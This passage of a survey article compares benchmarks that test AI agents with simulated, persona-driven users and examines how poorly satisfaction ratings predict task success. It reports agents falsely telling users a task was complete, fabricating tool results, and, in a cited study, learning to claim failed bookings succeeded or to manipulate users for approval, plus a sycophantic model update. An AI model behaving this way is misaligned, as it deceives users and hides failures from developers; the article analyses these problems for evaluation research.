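The 74 tasks come from two existing benchmarks. In the 38 information tasks, the agent gathers and compares information on live websites. In the 36 action tasks, it uses replicas of real sites to do things such as send an email or book a stay. An LLM judge scores each requirement of an information task separately, while a program passes or fails an action task as a whole. Task completion is the share of requirements met, so an action task scores either 0 or 1.

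The simulated users fall into four groups:

| Group | Age | Education | Household income | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25–54 | Master's degree | $100,000–200,000 | Senior | Moderate pressure |
| Practical | 25–54 | Bachelor's degree | $50,000–100,000 | Middle manager | On a deadline |
| Young | 18–34 | Some college | Under $25,000 | Student or entry level | Moderate pressure |
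| Older | 65–84 | Secondary school | $25,000–50,000 | Retired | No rush |

Each of the four groups has one persona in each of 11 domains, such as travel or health, for a total of 44 personas. A persona's profile has 37 attributes, including patience, frugality and eyesight. GPT-5.6-terra plays the user. It uses the profile and the original instruction to write the request as this person would, leaving out whatever the person wouldn't think to mention. The agent sees only the dialogue.

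Nine models each attempted every task five times, once with the original instruction and once for each of the domain's four personas, for a total of 3,330 runs.

### One task, from instruction to scores

In one action task, the agent must hire someone on a replica of a freelancing site by sending an offer. The user, an older person who watches costs, adds the condition that the agent must confirm a fixed price before sending anything.

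The agent may ask the user up to five questions. The user answers from the original instruction if it contains the answer, and otherwise makes up an answer that fits the profile. In this case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looked through the job and the candidates, filled in an offer for $1,800, then stopped and told the user that it hadn't sent anything.

The program found no offer on the site, so task completion was 0. GPT-5.6-terra, still in character, rated the result 2 out of 5 for satisfaction, because the user did want to hire someone. MiniMax M3 also stopped before sending the offer, and the same persona gave it a 5. The drafts may have differed, but the two ratings suggest that we can't learn much from a single satisfaction score.

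### Raised, engaged and met

Li and colleagues give each requirement three labels, to find out where things went wrong:

- raised: the user stated the requirement, clearly implied it, or confirmed it when the agent asked;
- engaged: the agent pursued it, addressed it or asked about it, whether or not it got it right;
- met: the outcome satisfies it.

Suppose a food order must include a pizza and cost less than $30. The user asks for a pizza but forgets to mention the price limit, so they have raised only the first requirement. If the agent orders the wrong dish, it has engaged with that requirement without meeting it.

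The labels are less informative for action tasks, where the program passes or fails all the requirements together. If the agent orders the right pizza but spends $35, both requirements count as not met, as if it had also ordered the wrong pizza. This affects few of the results below because most come from information tasks.

### Results by group

These are the averages over the nine models. The simulated users gave the satisfaction ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5.

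| Who asked | Task completion | Satisfaction | Fully completed | Top rating when fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 | 4.04 | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| Expert | 0.504 | 3.59 | 27.4% | 57.1% |
| Practical | 0.445 | 3.33 | 24.4% | 54.9% |
| Young | 0.414 | 3.42 | 22.9% | 76.3% |
| Older | 0.402 | 3.10 | 22.5% | 64.0% |

Across the four groups, completion averaged 0.441, which is 36% lower than with the original instruction. Every model lost between 28% and 45%.

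How the user groups ranked depended on the kind of task. On technology tasks, completion was 0.788 for experts and 0.360 for older users. On professional tasks, such as the hiring one, completion was lowest for experts (0.357) and highest for older users (0.452), probably because experts often wanted to see a draft first.

When the agent fully completed a persona's task, the simulated user gave the top rating 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the original instruction. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that completing a task isn't the same as serving the user. That is plausible, but the model that rated the original requests had no profile, and a rater told to be impatient or frugal may be harder to please. The two sets of completed runs also contain different tasks. Having a third group of users rate the same results with and without a profile would show how much of the gap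 comes from the rater.

### Rankings that change with the user

The best model depended on who asked:

| Model | Original | Expert | Practical | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.768 | 0.555 | 0.496 | 0.452 | 0.432 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.734 | 0.476 | 0.451 | 0.386 | 0.360 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.696 | 0.485 | 0.452 | 0.366 | 0.444 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.684 | 0.543 | 0.515 | 0.443 | 0.476 |
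| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.678 | 0.550 | 0.433 | 0.444 | 0.439 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second of nine on the original instructions but seventh with older users, while Grok 4.6 rose from sixth to first. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked second with older users and eighth with young ones.

Many of these changes could be noise, since each score comes from one run of 74 tasks. With older users, the first- and fifth-place scores differ by only 0.045. Even the average loss over all four groups has a margin of error of about 0.07 for a typical model. Gemini's fall is less likely to be noise, because it lost 0.311 on average, compared with 0.190 for Grok.

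### Where the points went

In 1,230 runs, a model scored lower for a persona than it had with the original instruction for the same task. Li and colleagues gave each of these runs one main cause:

| Main cause | Share of losing runs |
|---|---|
| The agent engaged with what the user raised but got something wrong | 59.9% |
| The agent missed only things the user never raised | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped early because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
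| The agent stopped early on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user raised | 2.1% |

The PersonaCUABench paper concludes that the main difficulty is carrying what the user said through a long series of actions. The table supports this less strongly than it seems, because it counts a run under the second cause, unraised requirements, only if the agent missed nothing else. On information tasks, 23.3% of losing runs missed only unraised requirements, but 45.7% missed at least one. Unraised requirements therefore played a part about twice as often as the table suggests.

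In one health task, the original instruction names three businesses. The older user asked only for a nearby gym, and Kimi K3 found one that the instruction doesn't name. The user was satisfied, but the agent failed every requirement in the rubric, as a human assistant given the same request would have.

Some runs would have scored lower by chance even with an identical request, and most of these would probably belong in the first row. When GPT-6 Astra repeated 152 of the information runs in a later experiment, 70 of the scores changed. That experiment also required it to ask a question, so not all the changes are random. Chance can't explain an average drop of 0.248, but it makes the list of causes less reliable.

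### Stops that the user asked for

The shares in the table count runs rather than points, which understates the importance of requested stops. These stops occur only in action tasks, where a failed run loses the whole point. The 2,664 persona runs included 138 requested stops, so counting them as successes would raise average completion by $138/2664 \approx 0.05$, to about 0.49. Requested stops are 11.2% of the losing runs but account for about a fifth of the total drop.

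Requested stops also distort the comparison between groups. They make up 20.2% of the losing runs for experts but 3.5% for young users, so a checker that did not penalize them would probably widen the experts' lead.

The satisfaction ratings only partly correct for this. Right after the agent stopped as requested, the simulated user considered the task done in 62% of cases. Li and colleagues then showed the simulated user that nothing had changed on the site, and the figure fell to 7%. The simulated user still had the original instruction to submit. So neither the program nor the second rating gives the agent credit for stopping as requested.

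The program can also pass an agent that hasn't finished the task. In one task, the agent was supposed to find a place for a group to stay and share it in the group chat. It told the user that it hadn't sent the link, but it passed because the program checks only the search.

### Giving the agent the profile or making it ask

To test whether agents fail because they don't know who the user is, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the user's profile and kept the opening requests the same. Completion fell by 0.027 on information tasks and rose by 0.028 on action tasks, though the rise could be due to chance.

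The agent adapted its answers by writing longer ones for experts and shorter ones for older users. Experts' satisfaction rose by 0.34 points, although their task completion didn't improve. For older users, the median answer was 2,378 characters instead of 2,688. Their task completion fell by 0.070 and their satisfaction didn't rise. The agent seems to have left out things they needed.

In another test, the agent had to ask at least one question before acting. Completion for the personas fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The agent asked 2.4 questions per task and took 9.5 more steps.

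One reason is that only 24% of the agents' 609 questions in the main experiment concerned a requirement the user had left out. More than half concerned something the user had already said.

The other reason is the simulated user, which added details that weren't in the task in 78% of its answers and contradicted the task in 9%. For example, one agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. The run with the original instruction passed because the agent never asked. In the forced-question test, completion of the original action tasks dropped from 0.583 to 0.472 because the agent followed conditions that the simulated user had made up. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that questions don't help real users, since real users generally know which year they want to travel.

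### How people checked the judges

GPT-5.6-terra plays the users, rates satisfaction and, in a separate conversation, judges whether the requirements were met. Two people checked its output on 22 of the tasks, covering 990 runs. Their judgments on the requirements matched the model's in 86.2% and 88.2% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 and 0.75.

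Kappa was much lower for whether the user had raised a requirement, at 0.47 and 0.20, although raw agreement was 88.1% and 84.7%. The model counted 82.6% of requirements as raised, and we can calculate from these figures that the two people counted about 92% and 97%. If they are right, users left less unsaid than the model's count suggests, which favors the view that agents mishandle what users tell them. But "raised" includes clear implications, so users may not have given the agent everything in the original instruction.

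The people agreed least with the satisfaction ratings. They gave exactly the same rating as the simulated user only about 37% of the time, and came within one point almost 80% of the time. They disagreed partly because the simulated user knew the original instruction, which the people were told not to consult. The ratings are useful for comparing large groups of runs, but not for deciding whether an agent served one user well.

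### Are these results about older people?

The older users in PersonaCUABench also have less education and lower incomes than the experts, and they are under no time pressure. Even if the personas were perfect, we couldn't tell which of these caused the difference.

The users' messages also reveal little of their personas. A judge that read only these messages found that on average 15.4% of the profile dimensions came through clearly, and accessibility needs hardly ever did. About 11% of the runs contained something that contradicted the profile, most often a request for a brief answer from an expert who was supposed to want every detail. Leaving these runs out barely changed the overall drop.

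The score of 0.402 measures how well agents handle one model's imitation of how a retired person with little money writes. Li and colleagues warn against applying the differences to real populations. That would require tests with real groups, such as the dialect speakers who played τ-bench's customers. It is safer to conclude that agents can score much higher with precise instructions than when the same task is requested in someone else's words.

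### Customers with emotions

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) varies the customer's mood across 580 tasks in ten domains, such as airlines, banking and telehealth. A customer might be frustrated, anxious, disappointed or excited, and also cold, hurried or distrustful. Customers who get fed up, for instance because the agent keeps asking redundant questions, can end the conversation unsatisfied, and the attempt then fails. In the original τ-bench, such questions carry no penalty.

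As with τ-bench, the choice of model to simulate the customer affects scores considerably. With Qwen3-235B as the customer, the best agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded in 55.9% of attempts and solved 32.2% of tasks in all three attempts. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, DeepSeek's average success rate rose to 77.5%, but GLM-5.3 did slightly better, at 78.6%.

These scores don't show that emotions make agents fail. The benchmark includes a neutral version of every task, but Singh and colleagues don't report how agents did on them. They also chose an emotion to suit each task's story, so the basketball tasks, for example, use only two of the 22 emotions. A difference in scores between excited and anxious customers could come from the tasks. An LLM judge classified the faults in failed conversations, and neglect of the customer's feelings made up less than 1.7% of them in every domain. Agents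 mostly misread the request or took the wrong actions, as they do with calm customers.

### The same request on different phones

Users can also differ in what is on their screens. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (October 2026), Park, Shim and Gong filled ten apps on a simulated phone with content to match each of ten personas. The personas have different Reddit feeds and liked songs, for example, but the apps work the same way. There are 30 kinds of task, such as opening a post or playing a song. Each comes in four versions, because the target is either the same for everyone or specific to the user, and the instruction either names the target or only describes it. This gives 120 tasks per persona.

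The researchers tested six fairly small open models. Average success ranged from 43.8% for one persona to 53.1% for another, a gap of 9.3 points. On tasks with the same instruction and target for everyone, the gap was 6.9 points. Some of this variation is probably luck in which posts and songs end up in a user's lists. By a rough calculation that treats attempts as independent, chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points overall and 8 points on the identical tasks, even if the ten phones were equally easy. The 6.9-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between personas.

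Park and colleagues also compared individual steps and found that agents were about 12 percentage points less likely to complete a step on a screen with personal content than on one that looked the same for everybody. In a typical failure, an agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling down to the right one. But picking one item from a list of twenty is harder than pressing a menu button, whether or not the list is personal. A stronger test would compare agents' performance on the same list screen with personal and with generic content.

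### All-user success

An average over users can hide the fact that an agent works for some people and not for others. Park and colleagues therefore also report what we can call all-user success:

$$\text{all-user success} = \frac{\text{tasks on which the agent succeeds for every user}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

Suppose one agent solves half the tasks for all ten users and never solves the rest, while another solves every task for only five of the ten users. Both have an average success of 50%, but all-user success is 50% for the first agent and 0% for the second.

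The six agents averaged between 47.5% and 53.7%, but their all-user success was only 16.7% to 25.8%. Their ranking also changed, with GUI-Owl slightly ahead of UI-TARS on average (49.5% against 48.5%) but behind it on all-user success (16.7% against 22.5%).

Training can move the two measures in opposite directions. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on example solutions, its average rose from 47.5% to 55.1%, but its all-user success fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. They then used reinforcement learning that compared the agent's results on the same task for different users, which raised the figures to 64.5% and 27.5%. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because they chose the training tasks partly based on earlier results for the ten test personas.

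All-user success depends on the number of users, since adding another can only lower it. A score for PersonaCUABench's four personas per task therefore wouldn't be comparable with one for ten phones. All-user success also falls when an agent is merely unreliable. An agent that solves every task 90% of the time for every user would succeed for all ten only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). Unreliability can be separated from differences between users by running each task ten times for each user and computing that user's pass^10. If all-user success is clearly lower than the average of these scores, the agent serves some users worse than others on the same tasks.

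## GAUGE: satisfactory conversations in which the task failed

In *GAUGE*, an Amazon study released in September (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), agents were just as likely to have failed the task in conversations that people rated satisfactory as in those they didn't. This is the strongest evidence against replacing fixed specifications with user satisfaction ratings, which a developer might want to do because users differ so much.

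### How the study works

Bodhwani and colleagues examined a common way of deciding which version of an agent to release. Simulated customers talk to each version, an LLM judge rates the transcripts, and the developer releases the version with the higher average rating. This costs a few cents per conversation, but developers rarely check whether agents that complete their tasks get higher ratings.

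To find out, the researchers ran 25 agent configurations on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks. They used 13 models from six companies, most of them at two levels of randomness, and got about 3,700 transcripts. The study compares four kinds of score:

- the reward, which is τ²-bench's own automatic pass or fail. Programs decide it for airline tasks. For retail tasks, a language model also checks a statement about the conversation, which changed the result in 4.5% of cases;
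- an informed judge, a language model that sees the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. It rates the agent from 1 to 7 as an operations supervisor would, with most weight on following the policy and resolving the task;
- a conversation-only judge, a language model that plays an ordinary shopper, sees only the messages, and rates from 1 to 7 how the conversation felt;
- three people, who also saw only the messages and rated 150 transcripts on the same scale.

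A rating of 5 or more counts as satisfactory.

In one retail task, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a small purple V-neck. The agent got 12 of the 13 tool calls right, left one order unchanged, and told him that both changes were complete. The human raters gave the conversation an average of 5.5 and both judges gave it a 7, but the reward was 0. The informed judge missed the mistake, which it could have found in the record of tool calls.

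### Why the base rate matters

People rated 40 of the 150 conversations satisfactory, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40, or 57.5%. This figure tells us little without the failure rate for the whole sample. If agents failed in 90% of all conversations, satisfaction would be a useful sign of success, but if they failed in only 20%, it would be a sign of failure.

The agents failed in 86 of the 150 conversations (57.3%). The failure rate was nearly the same in the satisfactory conversations (23 of 40, or 57.5%) as in the others (63 of 110, or 57.3%), so in this sample people's satisfaction does not help predict whether the agent succeeded.

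The 57.5% failure rate among satisfied customers depends on the sample, which was stratified and contained far more failures than a good agent would produce. If satisfaction is equally uninformative for an agent that fails 15% of its tasks, about 15% of its satisfied customers will have a failed task.

With only 40 conversations, the 57.5% has a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction. But across all 150, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.30 to 0.01), so this sample is consistent with at most a negligible positive relationship. People's ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return predicted success no better than their satisfaction ratings did.

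### What a judge must see

The informed judge did much better on the main set of transcripts. The agent had failed in 20.0% of the 1,460 conversations this judge accepted, compared with 40.2% of the whole set. This result isn't directly comparable with that of the human raters, who rated a different sample of 150 transcripts, so the table also includes both judges' results on that sample.

| Who rated | Transcripts | Failures among those rated satisfactory | Failures overall |
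|---|---|---|---|
| People | Sample of 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Conversation-only judge | Sample of 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Informed judge | Sample of 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Conversation-only judge | Main set | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Informed judge | Main set | 20.0% | 40.2% |

On the smaller sample, the informed judge still did better than the people, but by much less. Nearly half of the conversations it accepted were failures.

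Another comparison is how often each judge rates a random successful conversation above a random failed one, counting ties as half. On the main set, the informed judge did so 73% of the time and the conversation-only judge 49%, no better than chance. The people did so 44% of the time on their own sample.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it is given, not on how capable the model is. Their experiment can't fully establish this, because the two judges also had different instructions. One was told to check whether the agent resolved the task, and the other to assess how the conversation felt. A judge told to check whether the task was resolved might detect some failures from the messages alone.

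In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of seeing the evidence by asking the same simulated users to rate the agent before and after checking the website. On failed action tasks, average satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39 out of 5. The chance that a successful run got a higher rating than a failed one rose from 62% to 76%. Real customers may react similarly when the wrong T-shirt arrives, so a rating collected a week later could be much more informative than one from the end of the chat.

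### Deliberately degraded agents

The researchers also wanted to know whether the ratings would fall for agents that were certain to be bad. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations with the same prompt and tools, and damaged four of them with strict limits on the length of each output, the number of steps, or the number of errors allowed. These are the average scores for the standard configuration and the four damaged ones:

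| Configuration | Reward | Informed judge | Conversation-only judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 4.08 | 4.62 | 4.15 |
| At most 6 steps | 0.00 | 2.70 | 4.87 | 4.64 |
| At most 96 tokens per output | 0.20 | 2.27 | 3.68 | 2.94 |
| At most 72 tokens and 12 steps | 0.02 | 2.38 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| At most 48 tokens, stops after one error | 0.00 | 1.65 | 3.85 | 2.69 |

The agent limited to six steps never completed a task, yet people rated it slightly higher than the standard agent. It ran out of steps while it was still being helpful, before it could do anything wrong. The half-point difference could be due to chance, since people rated only about a dozen conversations per configuration, but they clearly didn't notice that this agent failed every task.

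People did notice the other three. Their ratings averaged about 4.2 across the eight working configurations and about 3.3 across the four damaged ones. This makes the overall result more puzzling, because the 150 rated transcripts apparently came from these 12 configurations. The damaged agents had lower ratings and nearly always failed, which should have made satisfaction and success correlate positively. Since the correlation was slightly negative, people probably preferred the failed conversations among those with working agents. Part of the reason may be that correct refusals pass the task but displease the customer.

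Satisfaction also depended on who the customer was. Each configuration served six personas, and the conversation-only judge's average rating ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 across them. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious and skeptical customers, but the two groups' ratings differed by 1.2 points.

The damaged agents are atypical, however. In the main set of transcripts, a limit cut the conversation short in only 3.5% of failures. In the rest, the conversation ended normally but the agent had done the wrong thing. A free check of whether the conversation finished would catch every agent that runs out of steps, but almost none of the ordinary failures.

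### Ranking validity and construct validity

A rating can put agents in the right order without measuring what it should. For example, shoe size ranks schoolchildren of all ages by reading ability quite well, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Shoe size has ranking validity in this group but no construct validity as a reading test, and it's useless for comparing two children in the same class.

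The informed judge ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as the reward did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, it scored the less successful agent higher in only 0.9% of pairs. When they differed by less, that figure rose to 31% (27 of 87 pairs), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For example, it gave GPT-5.4 an average score of 5.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 5.03, although GPT-5.4 succeeded on 77% of tasks and Opus on 84%.

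Developers often have to choose between two versions that are about this close, so the 31% matters more in practice than the 0.94. But its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 11.6% to 50.0%. The reward is also uncertain at this scale. A strong agent's success rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between two agents has a standard error of 4 or 5 points if the errors are independent. In some of the 27 pairs, the judge may therefore have preferred the agent that was actually better. Averaging four judges didn't help, because they mostly made the same mistakes. Declining to rank pairs whose ratings were too similar cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

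The conversation-only judge could also rank agents to some extent. It chose the worse agent in about 10% of pairs with a large difference, far better than guessing. So the claim that satisfaction carries essentially no information about success is too strong for averages over very different agents, since better models tend to be both more successful and more pleasant. But the judge could make serious mistakes. It gave one configuration of Qwen3-32B a score of 5.60 and GPT-5.4 a score of 5.56, although the Qwen configuration succeeded on only 37% of tasks.

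Comparing an LLM judge's ratings with people's wouldn't reveal the problem. Two LLM judges' ratings had a correlation of about 0.83 to 0.85 with people's satisfaction, which most developers would consider excellent, but people's satisfaction was unrelated to whether the task succeeded.

### Objections to the result

The people in the study read transcripts rather than being customers themselves. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. They also couldn't see the database. It isn't surprising that such ratings fail to predict the database's final state. People asked whether the agent had solved the problem might have done better, though perhaps not by much. The participants who played τ-bench's customers answered that question, and Zhou and colleagues found that their answers didn't track the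 reward either.

The reward can also be wrong. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 112 of Kimi K2.6's runs on τ²-bench's retail tasks and disagreed with the reward in 11. In eight of these the agent had succeeded but received a reward of 0, and in the other three it had failed but received a 1. One customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the task by transferring him to a human without returning anything. In another task, which evidently comes from the airline set, a customer cancels two reservations and asks what her other flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the answer key requires $1,628, which includes the flights she cancelled.

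Errors like these probably aren't random, because a customer is likely to be satisfied when the agent did the right thing and the answer key is wrong. If five of the 23 satisfactory failures were really successes, the failure rate among satisfactory conversations would fall from 57.5% to 45%. Random errors would matter little, since an error rate of 10% would shrink a real difference in failure rates between satisfactory and other conversations by only a fifth. Bodhwani and colleagues didn't have anyone check the reward on the transcripts that people rated, and such a check would be the most useful addition to the study.

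### The tutoring conversations

The study's second set of conversations partly addresses the objection about customers, because the raters had used the AI themselves. The set comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), in which 66 people chose a math problem, worked on it with an AI tutor, rated the tutor from 1 to 10, and submitted a final answer.

Of the 50 conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues used, 31 had a rating of at least 8, and 12 of these (38.7%) ended with a wrong answer. In one, where the learner gave the tutor a 10, the problem was to count the passes when each of 11 players passes a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but then congratulated the learner on a total of 165 instead of 330.

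So people who took part in a conversation can also be satisfied with a failure they can't detect. But the replication doesn't show that satisfaction is uninformative, because the study doesn't report how many of the other 19 conversations ended with a wrong answer. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 24%, if none did, to 62%, if all did. High ratings would be a bad sign if the rate were 24% and a very good one if it were 62%. The study instead compares the 38.7% failure rate among highly rated conversations with a fixed ceiling of 20%, which doesn't show whether high ratings predict success.

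### TRACE: when the agent misreads a tool result

GAUGE's failures arose naturally, so it can be hard to tell what went wrong in each. *When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong* (Shourya, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a benchmark that includes conversations built with known faults. Its 566 conversations cover 26 situations and use 30 tools, such as a calendar, email and a calculator. Faults appear in 384 of the conversations, and the other 182 are good.

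In one situation, the agent misreads a correct tool result and the user accepts the answer. For example, a calendar might show a meeting at 3:00 and the agent might say it's at 5:00. In another situation, a tool doesn't respond and the agent makes up a plausible result. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the conversations, including the users' messages and the tools' results. People checked 191 of the conversations in the benchmark, and an LLM judge checked the other 375.

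Shourya and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could tell good conversations from bad ones. Conversations count as hard if the user is satisfied despite a fault, and as easy otherwise. Every method in the table uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet except the reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer.

| Method | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|
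| SPUR, which looks for signs of satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| G-Eval, a general instruction to rate quality | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| SCOPE, the study's own method | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Skywork reward model | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

SPUR accepted almost every hard case. It did well on easy cases because the user's unhappiness reveals the fault. SCOPE extends SPUR with criteria about tools and the agent's behavior, some of which can fail a conversation on their own. It still missed about two thirds of the hard cases.

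A baseline that rejects every conversation would get all the hard cases right and have an overall accuracy of 68%, about the same as SPUR's. The reward model's 70% on hard cases is therefore impressive only because it also did reasonably well on easy ones.

TRACE also shows that a record of the tool calls isn't always enough to tell whether the task succeeded. In one example, a reminder tool reports success but never saves the reminder. The conversation looks exactly like one in which the reminder was saved, and Shourya and colleagues note that a judge would need to see the state of the world to tell them apart. τ²-bench checks this kind of state with its database comparison.

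The benchmark can't show how often satisfied users are wrong, because the models that wrote the users' messages were told to make the users satisfied. Some of the ag
faults it includes also wouldn't matter much to a user, such as unnecessary tool calls that still lead to the right answer. And it counts some blameless agents as failures. If a tool is down and the agent apologizes and suggests a sensible alternative, the conversation is still labeled "bad" because the user is unhappy.

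### Optimizing agents for approval

Bodhwani and colleagues warn developers never to rely on satisfaction alone, especially when improving an agent. They didn't train any agents, and the lack of correlation between satisfaction and success doesn't prove that training on satisfaction would do harm. If the two were unrelated, raising one would leave the other unchanged. The risk is that training would reward behavior that raises satisfaction by hiding a failure.

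Suppose a booking tool fails 10% of the time, and users approve of 90% of conversations in which the agent reports a successful booking but only 20% of those in which it reports an error. An honest agent gets approval in $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 83\%$ of conversations. An agent that always reports success gets it in 90%, so a developer who selects for approval will choose the dishonest agent.

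Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this behavior experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users who wanted to book something. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and the users tended to give negative feedback when the agent mentioned it. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The model was small and the users were simulated, but real users who can't see the tool calls would create the same incentive.

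A milder version of the problem occurred in a real product in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believes helped weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The ratings may not have been the main cause, since several things changed at once, but users' approval clearly failed as a safeguard.

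Combining satisfaction with a check of task success, as is usually advised, would stop a developer from choosing a pleasant agent that completes fewer tasks, but it wouldn't catch the dishonest booking agent. Both agents in the example succeed 90% of the time, so they score the same on the state check, and the dishonest one still has the higher approval. To tell them apart, a scorer has to compare what the agent told the user with what the tools returned, and most of the methods tested on TRACE did this poorly. Developers also can't count on an LLM judge to remove the bad examples from the training data. When Williams and colleagues tried this, it reduced harmful behavior in some settings, but in others the agent learned subtler forms of manipulation.

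## How the benchmarks differ and when their results can be compared across settings

GAUGE could compare several kinds of score because they all applied to the same tasks. The main benchmarks differ in their tasks, their scoring rules, who plays the user, and what people have checked.

| Benchmark | Preferences | Where the evidence for them lies | Who plays the user | What the score measures | What people checked or tried |
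|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Outcome | The user's answers | A language model | Final database and required text | Answer keys; whole conversations, with people as customers |
| UserBench | Outcome | Hints in reply to questions | GPT-4o | Quality of the option chosen for each part of a trip | Travel options |
| AppWorld-UL | Missing details, alternatives, approvals | The user's answers | A language model with a fixed list of answers | Final state of the apps, and whether the agent asked every expected question | 312 of the simulated user's replies |
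| iPrefBench | Outcome | A log of past activity, and the user's answers | A language model | Every rubric item, according to an LLM judge | The judge's verdicts |
| APOLLO | Outcome | One earlier conversation | Nobody (the request is fixed) | Match with reference calls | Conversations and requests |
| UserToolBench | Mostly outcome | Earlier conversations | A language model, in advance | Match with reference calls, exact or relaxed | Conversations and reference calls |
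| VitaBench 2.0 | Outcome, changing over time | Years of conversations and activity | GPT-4.1 | Every rubric item, according to GPT-4.1 | Profiles and activity records |
| PrefIx | Interaction | A sample conversation, and the user's reactions | GPT-4.1 | Share of reference calls made; ratings from four LLM judges | Ratings of 20 interactions |
| PersonaCUABench | Whatever the persona asks for | The request, and the user's answers | GPT-5.6-terra | Share of requirements met; the simulated user's satisfaction | Labels and ratings for 990 runs |

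### What a percentage means

The benchmarks count successes differently. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 35.7% of AppWorld-UL's compositional tasks, but scored 21.3% on a stricter measure that gives credit only if the agent solves every variant of the same scenario. In VitaBench 2.0, which model ranks first depends on how successes are counted. Chen and colleagues ran each task four times, and with the full history DeepSeek-R1 solved the most tasks at least once (69.1%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 4.6). But it solved only 13.1% of the tasks all four times, compared with 33.7% for Claude.

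Scores also depend on which parameters they include. Song and colleagues leave out parameters that the task fixes. Suppose a booking has five parameters, three stated in the request and two that depend on the user's preferences, and the agent gets one of those two wrong. The agent scores 80% if all five count equally, 50% if only the preferences count, and 0% if everything must be right.

Then there is the score that an agent can get without serving the user at all. This floor is 38% on τ-bench's original airline tasks, where an agent can pass by doing nothing. It is about 20% for sensible guessing in UserBench and at most 9% for the models that tried VitaBench 2.0 with no information about the user. If $s$ is the score and $f$ the floor, the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves is

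$$\frac{s - f}{1 - f}.$$

A score of 40% then becomes about 3% on τ-bench, 25% on UserBench and 34% on VitaBench 2.0. This corrects for the floor but not for how hard the tasks are.

Even results from the same benchmark may not be comparable if the customers differ. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced τ²-bench's default retail customer with their six personas, the average success of 12 agent configurations fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

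The benchmarks also differ in what people checked. Reviewers corrected APOLLO's conversations, which were the test material, while PrefIx's volunteers checked the judges. In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues also compared people's satisfaction ratings with those of a separate LLM judge. One person gave exactly the same rating as this judge 49% of the time and another 58%, considerably more often than they agreed with the simulated users. But on action tasks the judge rated a successful run above a failed one only 56% of the time, compared with 62% for the simulated users. A developer who chose the judge because it agreed better with people would therefore learn less about whether the agent had succeeded.

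It is safer to compare agents within one benchmark, with the same simulated user and judge. Rankings may also carry over to other benchmarks to some extent. PersonaCUABench and τ-Emotion-Bench have four models in common:

| Model | PersonaCUABench, average completion for the four groups | τ-Emotion-Bench, tasks solved in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 49.6% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.7% | 32.2% |
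| MiniMax M3 | 38.1% | 17.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Qwen and DeepSeek did better than the other two models on both benchmarks, but the order within each pair is reversed between the benchmarks. This is consistent with the two benchmarks ranking models the same way when the differences are large but not when they are small, though four models are too few to be sure.

### How much of the possible variety is tested

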